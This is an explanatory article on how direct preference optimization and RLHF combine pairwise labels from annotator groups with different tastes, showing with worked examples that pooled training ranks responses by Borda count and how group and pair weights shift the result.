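# Training one policy on the preferences of several groups: how group weights and pair weights enter pairwise alignment objectives

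## Background: pairwise labels, the Bradley-Terry model and direct preference optimization

Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. Researchers call this assignment of probabilities a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(a) for the probability of response a. Each formula below applies to a single prompt, which the notation omits. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model, π_ref, and later training should keep the policy close to it.

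That later training uses pairwise labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. When annotators belong to groups with different tastes, the labels mix those tastes, and the policy's answers then depend partly on the proportions of the mixture and on which pairs the annotators were shown. To follow these group and pair weights through training, we first need the standard method in the case it was designed for, where all annotators share one taste.

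### Why annotators compare instead of scoring

Scoring responses from 1 to 10 requires the annotator to hold a consistent standard from one item to the next, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on rating chatbots, points out. Comparing two responses needs no such standard because the annotator judges only that pair. However, a comparison yields a single bit, whereas scores give both the order of the responses and the distance between them.

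Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. In all seven, scores converted into comparisons were less accurate than comparisons collected directly. People who compared the areas of two circles picked the wrong one 6% of the time, while people who estimated each area as a number put the circles in the wrong order 18% of the time. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. Comparing was also faster, with a median time of 144 seconds against 525 for scoring in a task on spelling mistakes.

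The gap was narrower in the two tasks without a right answer, which are closer to judging a chatbot. It was 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines, and 22% against 27% for rating the relevance of search results. "Error" in those two tasks meant disagreement between subjects, which counts as noise only if everyone has the same taste. People who label language-model output also disagree often. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of comparisons among four candidates, and with a contractor's labelers on 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries.

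Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a binary label discards the strength of a preference. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements look identical in the labels. They prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always pick the best available model, because comparisons do not show which prompts should take priority. To measure strength, they asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response, on more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer per item. A model fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a squared error about 56% lower than a model fitted to comparisons. The test favours the model fitted to amounts, since it was tested on the same kind of data, but noise alone would not have produced the gap. Comparisons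 remain the usual form of label.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to numbers, a model must connect the two. The usual one assumes that each response a has a reward r(a), a number for how good the annotator finds it, and that the annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a≻b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the Bradley-Terry model in 1952; Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s to rank players in tournaments. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the same formula from a theory of individual choice. Under the Luce choice rule, a person has an implicit distribution p over the options and picks a over b with probability p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). This is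 the Bradley-Terry model with r = log p.

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If annotators compare a with b and c with d, but compare neither a nor b with c or d, the labels also don't determine the rewards of a and b relative to those of c and d. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any two responses.

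Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the logistic form fits people, because the payments in their data are more concentrated around the centre, with thinner tails, than a logistic distribution. This inference seems weak, since Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise within one comparison is logistic, not that reward differences across thousands of pairs are. The model is still commonly used, with both human and machine judges. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a language model compares training documents in pairs, because the scores it gives well-curated documents separately are close together. Each document enters seven comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the outcomes gives the ranking.

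### Two stages: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

The older way to use the labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the labels. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(a_w) − r(a_l)) over the data, where a_w is the winner of a comparison and a_l the loser. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They then adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to maximize

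E_π[r(a)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses drawn from π. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and a policy without a penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

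This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. Define the distribution

π°(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_a π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we write π_ref in terms of π°, the objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π°). The first term does not depend on π. The second term is never positive and equals zero only when π = π°, so π° is the best policy. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(a)/β) and divides by Z. A small β makes the multiplier extreme, which strongly affects how much probability minority answers keep.

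The two-stage method still needs reinforcement learning despite this formula, because Z is a sum over every possible response, and text has far too many possible responses to add up. Developers instead approach π° step by step, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has to draw samples from the model throughout training.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both Z and the separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

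r(a) = β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z.

Call the first term on the right the score, s(a) = β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call it the induced reward, because it is the reward for which π would be optimal. Now put r into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term β·log Z is the same for both responses and cancels, leaving P(a≻b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)). The right-hand side contains nothing but the policy and the reference. A developer can therefore fit the policy to the labels directly, by minimizing

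L = −E[log σ(s(a_w) − s(a_l))],

where the average runs over the labels. This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). It is the reward model's loss with the score in place of the reward, and minimizing it takes no sampling and no reinforcement learning.

The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training updates the parameters, already weights each pair. Each label raises log π(a_w) and lowers log π(a_l), both scaled by β·σ(s(a_l) − s(a_w)). The σ term is near one when the policy strongly favors the losing response, and near zero when it strongly favors the winning one. (An appendix of the DPO paper swaps the winner and loser in this derivation, but the main text is correct.) When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weight, it degenerated into repeating a word.

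In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's summary 57% of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants of DPO into a taxonomy.

### An example with two responses

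Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short answer a and a long answer b. The reference model gives the short answer 20% of the time and the long one 80%. Annotators share one reward function with r(a) = log 3 ≈ 1.099 and r(b) = 0, so they prefer the short answer with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 75%.

With β = 1, the solution multiplies 0.2 by 3 and 0.8 by 1. Dividing the results, 0.6 and 0.8, by their sum, Z = 1.4, gives 43% for the short answer and 57% for the long one. The policy still gives the long answer more often, although three in four labels favour the short one, because the long answer's reference probability was so much higher. With a small enough β, the policy gives the short answer more often.

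| β | π(a) | π(b) | s(a) | s(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.762 | −0.336 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.621 | −0.478 |
| 0.1 | 0.99993 | 0.00007 | 0.161 | −0.938 |

In every row, s(a) − s(b) equals the true reward difference of 1.099, up to rounding. The three policies differ greatly but predict the labels equally well. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, so the lower rows are the realistic ones.

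DPO reaches the same policies from the labels alone. Let m = s(a) − s(b). At the start the policy equals the reference, so both scores and m are zero, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If annotators prefer a in 75% of labels, the loss is −0.75·log σ(m) − 0.25·log(1 − σ(m)), and its slope in m is σ(m) − 0.75. The slope starts at −0.25, so training raises m until σ(m) = 0.75, which happens at m = log 3. The loss is then at its minimum of 0.562, which is above zero because the annotators' labels are inconsistent.

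### What the fit recovers

The same calculation works for any number of responses. Each pair (a,b) adds a term to the loss with slope μ(a,b)·(σ(s(a) − s(b)) − P(a≻b)), where μ(a,b) is the pair's weight, for instance how often it occurs in the data. If one reward function r generated all the labels, then setting s = r + C, for any constant C, makes every slope zero. No other scores do this if the compared pairs connect all the responses. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, C = −β·log Z.

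This result does not depend on the weights μ. Showing annotators one pair a thousand times as often as another makes the estimate for that pair more precise, but with unlimited labels the scores are the same. This independence from μ relies on there being a single reward function.

The result also assumes many labels per pair, but Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically hold only one. With a single label, the observed share is 0% or 100%, and the loss keeps falling as m grows without limit. The method presumably still works because a network shares its parameters across prompts, so labels on similar pairs can substitute for repeated labels on the same pair.

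*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that if annotators follow the Luce choice rule, the recovered reward equals log p plus a constant, where p is the annotator's implicit distribution over responses. Reward modelling then amounts to estimating p. In a test with a simulated annotator whose p had two peaks on a line, a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons reproduced both peaks. Under the same assumption, DPO converges to a policy proportional to π_ref(a)·p(a)^(1/β), where the exponent 1/β sharpens or flattens the annotator's distribution. In the example above, p would be 75% and 25%, and at β = 1 the formula gives the same 43% and 57% as before.

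When applied to text, the Luce rule favors short sentences, because a long sentence's probability is a product of more word probabilities and is therefore lower. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator with a model that they had trained only on long sentences, and under the Luce rule this annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length reduced this to 5%. The problem comes from treating p as a distribution over sentences. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with free rewards does not need that interpretation, so it avoids the problem.

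### One reward function or several

RLHF and DPO both assume that one reward function captures the interests of the whole population, which Shirali and colleagues call the preference homogeneity assumption. Liu and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of conventional DPO because, they argue, it tilts the policy towards the majority. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a simple violation, with one annotator who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and the fitted model produced lukewarm coffee.

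Without the assumption, each group has its own reward function. A group here is a set of annotators who share a reward function, and the Bradley-Terry model still holds within each group.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w_g | Group share: the fraction of the population, or of the labels, that belongs to group g |
| r_g(a) | The reward of response a for group g |
| P(a≻b) | Pooled preference probability, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a to b: Σ_g w_g·σ(r_g(a) − r_g(b)) |
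| μ(a,b) | Pair weight: how much the pair (a,b) counts in the loss, through sampling frequency or an explicit factor |
| s(a) | Score of response a under the policy: β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) |
| β | Strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to π_ref |

With a single group, P reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The weight w_g can mean a group's share of the users or its share of the labels, and these can easily differ. For example, a group that makes up a tenth of a product's users may supply a third of the labels, or none. The loss contains only the share of the labels.

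## How several tastes become one set of labels

Most preference datasets record which response won each comparison but not who judged it. If the annotators belong to groups with different tastes, the developer sees only their combined choices. The fraction of labels in which a beats b is then the pooled preference probability, and its formula can be derived from how each label is generated.

Suppose a developer draws an annotator at random and shows them a and b. With probability w_g the annotator belongs to group g, and members of that group prefer a with probability σ(r_g(a) − r_g(b)). Multiplying the two and adding over the groups gives

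P(a≻b) = Σ_g w_g·σ(r_g(a) − r_g(b)).

The averaging does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity without assuming anything about how annotators decide.

The formula averages choice probabilities, which gives a different result from averaging rewards. Take two groups of equal size, one with a reward difference of 4 in favour of a and the other with a difference of 1 in favour of b. Their choice probabilities for a are 0.982 and 0.269, so P(a≻b) = 0.625. The average reward difference is 1.5, so averaging rewards would give σ(1.5) = 0.818. If the first group's difference rose from 4 to 40, the average difference would rise to 19.5, but P would only reach 0.634, because a group can add no more to P than its share of the population.

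### Why the mixture is not a Bradley-Terry model

Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a is preferred to b, log(P/(1 − P)), equal r(a) − r(b). The log-odds of a over c are therefore the sum of those of a over b and b over c. With only two responses, the model can fit any probability between 0 and 1. With three, the log-odds for two of the pairs determine those for the third, and a mixture of groups' preferences need not satisfy this constraint.

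Shirali and colleagues prove that the pooled preferences of several groups may not fit a Bradley-Terry model, even when each group's preferences do. Under Bradley-Terry, P(a≻b)·P(b≻c)·P(c≻a) must equal the same product with every preference reversed. In their example, two equally large groups assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 to responses a, b and c. Averaging the groups' preference probabilities gives products of 0.0478 and 0.0491.

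The groups in this example agree on the ranking and differ only in how much they like the third response, but that is enough to keep the mixture from fitting a Bradley-Terry model exactly. The error is tiny. From the other two pairs, Bradley-Terry predicts that the third response beats the first 91.9% of the time, and the mixture gives 91.7%. A developer would need tens of thousands of labels on that pair to notice the difference. The error is much larger when the groups have opposed tastes.

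### Three groups and a cycle

Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses a≻b≻c, 35% rank them b≻c≻a, and 25% rank them c≻a≻b, and each annotator always follows their own ranking. Adding up the groups that favour the first response in each pair gives

- P(a≻b) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65
- P(b≻c) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75
- P(c≻a) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, even though no individual annotator has circular preferences. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

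A Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce these figures. The odds of a over b are 13 to 7 and those of b over c are 3 to 1. Under the model, the odds of a over c must be the product of these, 39 to 7, which is a probability of about 0.85, but the true figure is 0.40. No single reward function can fit all three pairs exactly, and how closely it fits each one depends on how the loss weights them.

Real annotators are less consistent than this. Suppose instead that each annotator's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward drops by the same amount from their first choice to their second as from their second to their third.

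| Annotators | P(a≻b) | P(b≻c) | P(c≻a) | P(a≻c) | P(a≻c) predicted from the first two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never waver | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Reward step of 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Reward step of 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Noise moves every probability towards one half. At a step of 1 the cycle is gone and the majorities rank the responses a≻b≻c, but the prediction is still eight points off. The absence of cycles in a dataset therefore does not show that the annotators share one taste.

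### Who labels which pair

So far every group has labelled every pair at the same rate. In practice some groups label more than others, and they may label different pairs. Let μ_g(a,b) be the rate at which members of group g label the pair (a,b). The group's effective share at that pair is

w_g·μ_g(a,b) / Σ_h w_h·μ_h(a,b),

and this takes the place of w_g in the mixture formula. If a 30% minority labels a pair half as often as everyone else, its effective share there is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If the minority always chooses b and the majority always chooses a, then a wins 82% of the labels, although only 70% of the people prefer it.

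Effective shares that vary between pairs can also hide a conflict. In the three-group population, suppose the 35% group never labels the pair (a,c). Response c then wins 25/65, or 38%, of the labels on that pair, so the majorities no longer form a cycle. They give the ranking a≻b≻c, which 40% of the annotators hold.

The design of a dataset often fixes these shares without anyone choosing them. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the MultiPref dataset has 10,461 pairs, each labelled twice by crowdworkers and twice by experts. Experts thus have an effective share of one half on every pair, whatever their share among users. The PRISM dataset assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two annotators judge the same item, and one group has an effective share of 100% on each pair. Tastes then mix only because the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

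Filtering the pairs changes the groups' shares again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, 87 participants compared answers to their own past queries. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs where the participant had called one response "much better", because people repeated those judgments more reliably. But a group whose members tend to answer "slightly better" would lose most of its influence under such a rule. If the developer knows each annotator's group, reweighting can correct the shares.

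### Keeping every label, the fraction or the majority

When several annotators label the same pair, the developer must decide what to store. If seven of ten prefer response a, the developer can keep all ten labels, record the fraction 0.7 (a soft label), or record only that the majority chose a.

The first two options differ only in how they weight pairs. With m = s(a) − s(b), ten separate labels, seven of them for a, contribute −7·log σ(m) − 3·log σ(−m) to the DPO loss. This is ten times the soft-label loss, −0.7·log σ(m) − 0.3·log σ(−m), so both reach their minimum at σ(m) = 0.7. Keeping every label makes a pair with ten labels count ten times as much as a pair with one, whereas soft labels count both equally unless the developer multiplies by the number of labels.

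Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a related result for classification in general. Training on one label drawn at random from the annotators' answers has the same expected loss as training on the full distribution of those answers. Sampling only adds noise to the gradient, and the noise grows as the annotators disagree more.

They also tested a majority vote, on 10,000 small images that many people had classified. The error in predicting the human distribution, measured by negative log-likelihood, was 0.51 for both soft and sampled labels and 0.73 for the majority vote. Accuracy fell by only about one point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the loss. The images aren't preference data, but the argument about the loss applies directly to preferences.

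A majority vote turns a preference share of 0.7 into 1, so a minority of 30% has the same influence as no minority. As with a single label, the loss for that pair has no minimum. In the three-group population, majority votes would produce three unanimous labels that contradict one another. Li and colleagues write that training on such verdicts "erases minority viewpoints by construction".

Majority voting only partly erases the minority's preference when panels are small. If 70% of the annotator population prefers a and 30% prefers the other response, a majority favours a in 78% of three-person panels, 84% of five-person panels and 98% of 25-person panels. Adding annotators therefore makes the recorded labels more one-sided if the developer keeps only each panel's winner.

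*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on social choice and AI, describes the single label as more common and notes that some developers weight votes by each annotator's estimated reliability. If that estimate depends on agreement with other annotators, people with minority tastes will look unreliable and lose still more weight.

Soft labels also discard information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns MultiPref's four judgments per pair into a fraction, counting either "clearly better" or "slightly better" as one vote and a tie as half a vote for each side. The resulting label is a multiple of one eighth and doesn't show which votes came from experts or how strong each preference was.

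There is also a dispute about what a fraction near one half means. When DPO trains on a soft label p, training stops once the policy's scores reproduce the split. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects that a label of 0.5 means the two responses are equally good, so the pair should not move the policy. It instead multiplies m by 2p − 1 inside the loss. At the start of training, a pair at 0.55 then pulls a tenth as hard as a unanimous one, but the pull never reverses, so the majority's response can keep gaining. A label of 0.5 does mean indifference if everyone has the same taste, but in a mixed population it can also mean that the two halves want opposite things, in which case the pair matters a great deal to both.

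A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between collecting several labels per pair and labeling more pairs. Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict pooled preference probabilities, either from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or from 50,000 prompts with one. The squared error was lower with one label on both models they tried (0.076 versus 0.097 on Gemma-2-9B, and 0.089 versus 0.114 on Qwen-2.5-7B). But the training methods also differed, and under a different scoring rule the single-label advantage nearly vanished on Gemma and reversed on Qwen. The labels came from another language model playing random personas. The results at least suggest that a model can learn the proportions of a mixture of preferences from single binary labels spread over enough prompts, even though no pair shows a split.

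### Disagreement between people and noise within a person

A pooled probability of 0.7 that people prefer a to b can come from different populations. In one, each person would choose a 70% of the time. In another, 70% of people always choose a and 30% always choose b. With one label per person, the two datasets look identical. A policy that always answers a gives everyone in the first population the answer they prefer, but gives 30% of the second population the answer they never choose.

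Having each annotator label the same pair twice distinguishes the two cases. The chance that an annotator chooses a both times is 0.7² = 0.49 in the first population and 0.70 in the second. Shirali and colleagues subtract the square of the pooled probability from this chance, which leaves 0 in the first population and 0.21 in the second. They use the result to estimate how much reward differences vary between people.

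Few studies collect such repeats, but those that do find both kinds of variation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first answered "much better" and 59% where they had answered "slightly better". If each answer independently matched the side the person favours with probability 0.8, two answers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Under that assumption, a population with a single shared taste could still produce labels that split 80 to 20. The sample is very small. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so outright reversals were probably rarer than 32%.

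Noise does not explain all of the disagreement between annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. The same person gave stable ratings when a pair came back later in reverse order, but different people agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Tastes probably differ at least as much as these judgments of similarity.

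### Fitting one annotator to two

Dumoulin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what goes wrong when a model assumes one annotator but the labels come from several, a mismatch they call annotator misspecification. In their coffee experiment, one annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot, but the fitted model predicted a preference for lukewarm coffee. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, the first annotator's favourite temperatures clustered tightly around −2.5 and the second's more loosely around 2.5. The first supplied 40% of the labels and the second 60%, and the data did not record which of them gave each label.

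For comparison, they simulated a single annotator who likes both temperatures, with the same two peaks and the same 40% and 60% weights. The only difference is that the single annotator averages the two tastes before choosing, whereas in the mixture each annotator chooses first and the choices are then averaged across the dataset. Their formulas give the following probabilities, with lukewarm at 0 on the scale.

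| Comparison | One annotator who likes both | Two annotators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Iced beats hot | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Iced beats lukewarm | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Hot beats lukewarm | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Lukewarm coffee is almost never an individual annotator's first choice, but both annotators rank it second, so in the pooled labels it beats iced 60% of the time and loses only narrowly to hot. A model with one reward function per temperature fits these wins as though somebody liked lukewarm coffee.

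A repeat of the experiment used sentences from a news corpus. One simulated annotator was a language model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other was a model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The first nearly always preferred a short sentence to a long one and the second nearly always the reverse, so mixing the two equally made the labels for such pairs almost random. After training on 32,768 pooled comparisons, the policy wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because neither annotator model had trained on sentences of 21 to 29 tokens. The control provides better evidence. When the labels came from a single simulated annotator that favored both lengths, the policy produced short and long sentences, with few in between.

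As a remedy in the coffee experiment, the researchers also fitted two copies of the model at once, starting from slightly different parameters, and predicted each label as a mixture of the two copies' choices. This recovered both temperature peaks without annotator identities, but it required knowing the number of groups in advance and failed on the sentences. Statisticians had already proposed mixtures of Bradley-Terry models for this purpose, for example in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). A review, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), still lists efficient fitting algorithms with proven convergence among the open problems.

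## What the pooled loss converges to

Suppose a developer trains with DPO on pooled labels for one prompt, with unlimited labels and every pair of responses compared equally often. If all annotators shared one reward function, the scores would converge to that reward plus a constant. No single reward function usually fits a mixture of groups, so the scores converge to a compromise determined by the gradient of the loss.

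### The pooled gradient

As with a single group, each pair (a,b) gives the loss a slope of σ(s(a) − s(b)) − P(a≻b) in s(a). Training moves against the slope, so the total push on the score of a is

Σ_b [P(a≻b) − σ(s(a) − s(b))],

where b runs over the other responses. The first term is how often a beats b in the labels, and the second is how often the current scores predict that it will. A response that wins more often than predicted moves up.

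Write P_g(a≻b) for the preference probability within group g. Since P(a≻b) = Σ_g w_g·P_g(a≻b) and the shares sum to one, the push equals

Σ_g w_g · Σ_b [P_g(a≻b) − σ(s(a) − s(b))].

The inner sum is the gradient that group g's labels alone would produce at the same scores. Pooling the labels therefore gives the same gradient as computing each group's gradient separately and adding them, weighted by group share.

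Suppose that in the three-group population whose majorities form a cycle, each annotator always labels the same pair the same way. At the start of training all scores are zero, so every predicted probability is one half, and each group's labels push the scores as follows.

| Group | Push on a | Push on b | Push on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, a≻b≻c | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 35%, b≻c≻a | −0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |
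| 25%, c≻a≻b | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The largest group pushes the policy strongly toward a, but the 35% group pushes it almost as strongly away. Most of the groups' pushes cancel out, and b receives the largest net push.

Averaging the gradient over groups does not average the solutions that the groups would reach alone. With two equal groups and two responses, as before, suppose one group has a reward difference of 4 in favour of a and the other a difference of 1 in favour of b. Trained separately, they would bring the score difference m = s(a) − s(b) to 4 and −1, which average 1.5. At m = 1.5, the predicted probability that a wins is 0.82. The first group prefers a 98% of the time, so its labels push m up by only 0.98 − 0.82 = 0.16, while the second prefers a 27% of the time, so its labels push m down by 0.82 − 0.27 = 0.55. Training therefore lowers m until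 the two pushes balance at 0.36 each, at m = 0.51.

DPO would find the average reward only if averaging the groups' choice probabilities gave the same result as applying σ to the average reward difference. Shirali and colleagues show that the derivation of DPO needs this step, and that it is only an approximation. The approximation is good when the groups' reward differences are small, because σ is nearly a straight line around zero. For a reward difference z between −1 and 1, σ(z) stays within 0.02 of ½ + z/4.

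### Where the gradient is zero

The scores stop moving when every push is zero, which means that for every response a

Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b P(a≻b).

The right-hand side is the number of comparisons that a wins on average if it is compared once with every other response. The left-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict. Training makes these two totals match, but the predicted and actual win rates against any particular response can still differ.

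The observed total divided by the number of opponents is the Borda count of a, the average probability that a beats an opponent. After training, the scores rank the responses by Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They add to each side a comparison of a with itself, counted as a tie, which contributes one half. The left-hand side is then f(s(a)), where f(t) = Σ_b σ(t − s(b)). The sum now runs over all responses, so f is the same function for every a. Since f increases with t, one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

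The equation for the totals goes back to Zermelo's work on tournaments, where a single strength per player generated the results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the ranking result for hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion the annotator applied, which varies when a developer merges helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent pairs and a freely adjustable value for each response. They add a small penalty on large values, which guarantees a finite solution when one response always wins, without changing the order.

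Shirali and colleagues restate the theorem for DPO, where the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) ranks the responses by Borda count. The Borda winner is therefore the response whose probability grows by the largest factor. It isn't necessarily the response that the policy gives most often, because the reference policy may have given another response a much higher probability. They also point out that identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, uses the Borda count itself as its objective. IPO and DPO therefore favour the same response, but at the same β they can favour it to different degrees, because Borda counts lie between 0 and 1 while scores are unbounded.

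When some pairs are more frequent than others, the Borda count becomes an average over whichever opponents the annotators happened to see, which can change the ranking.

### The three-group population

In the three-group population, a beats b in 65% of labels and c in 40%, so its Borda count is 0.525. The counts for b and c are computed the same way. Solving the zero condition with a uniform reference policy gives these results.

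| Response | First choice of | Borda count | Score | π at β = 1 | π at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 0.525 | 0.07 | 35% | 33% |
| b | 35% | 0.550 | 0.13 | 38% | 65% |
| c | 25% | 0.425 | −0.20 | 27% | 2% |

Response b wins, although more people rank a first and 65% prefer a to b. At β = 1 the policy stays close to uniform. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, a 2.5-point lead in Borda count becomes a 32-point lead in the policy's probabilities, and the response that a quarter of the population likes best gets almost no probability.

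The fit is poor on every pair. The scores predict that a beats b 48% of the time, b beats c 58% and c beats a 43%, and each prediction is 17 percentage points below the true figure. The model predicts the wrong majority for a against b and for c against a. The gradient is still zero because the errors cancel for each response. For example, a beats b more often than predicted and beats c less often than predicted, by the same amount. The groups' contributions to the gradient also cancel. The 40% group still pushes a's score up by 0.38, compared with 0.40 at the start, and the other two groups together push it down by 0.38.

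The Borda result determines only the order of the scores. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, claims that DPO raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda count. This doesn't hold in the table, where b's Borda count is 1.3 times c's, but the factor by which DPO multiplies b's probability is 1.4 times the factor for c at β = 1 and 29 times at β = 0.1.

A developer who reduces each pair to its majority vote before training gets a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In this population each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three scores are zero and training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

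### A summary length that no group strongly wants

Shirali and colleagues use an example to show how pooled training can favour a mediocre answer. Three equally large groups judge short, medium and long summaries. One group strongly favours long ones, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
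| Reward for group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count. It beats a short summary in 73% of the labels from groups A and C and 5% of those from group B, an average of 50.3% across the three groups. The result against a long summary is the same. Short and long summaries each win half of the labels when compared with each other.

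The margin is only half a percentage point, and it depends on the exact rewards. If groups A and B valued their favourite at 5 instead of 4, medium would win 49.3% of its comparisons and come last on both measures. With the other rewards fixed, the two measures disagree only when the favourite's reward is between 3 and about 4.2.

A more robust problem is that DPO fits almost equal scores to the three lengths, with medium only 0.013 above the other two. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time and short and long ones 32% each. The optimal policy for the average reward would write short and long summaries 49% of the time each, and medium ones less than 2%. The strong preferences of groups A and B almost cancel in the labels, and what remains is too weak to move the policy far from its reference.

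Shirali and colleagues find a similar disagreement in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Of the respondents, 45% leaned Republican, 48% Democratic and 7% neither way. After estimating a reward for each option in each group, the researchers found that the third option had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average reward put "not at all likely" first, which was the Republicans' top preference. The two rankings can therefore differ on real opinions, but the example is weaker evidence of harm, since the options describe people's own plans and people wouldn't want a chatbot to choose one for everybody.

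### Borda count as a compromise

The Borda count is arguably a reasonable way to settle disagreement. Halpern and colleagues say it favours broad acceptability over depth of support, so polarizing responses rank low. They also say it selects the response to which no subgroup strongly objects. That claim is too strong, because in the three-group population the winner, b, is the last choice of 25% of people.

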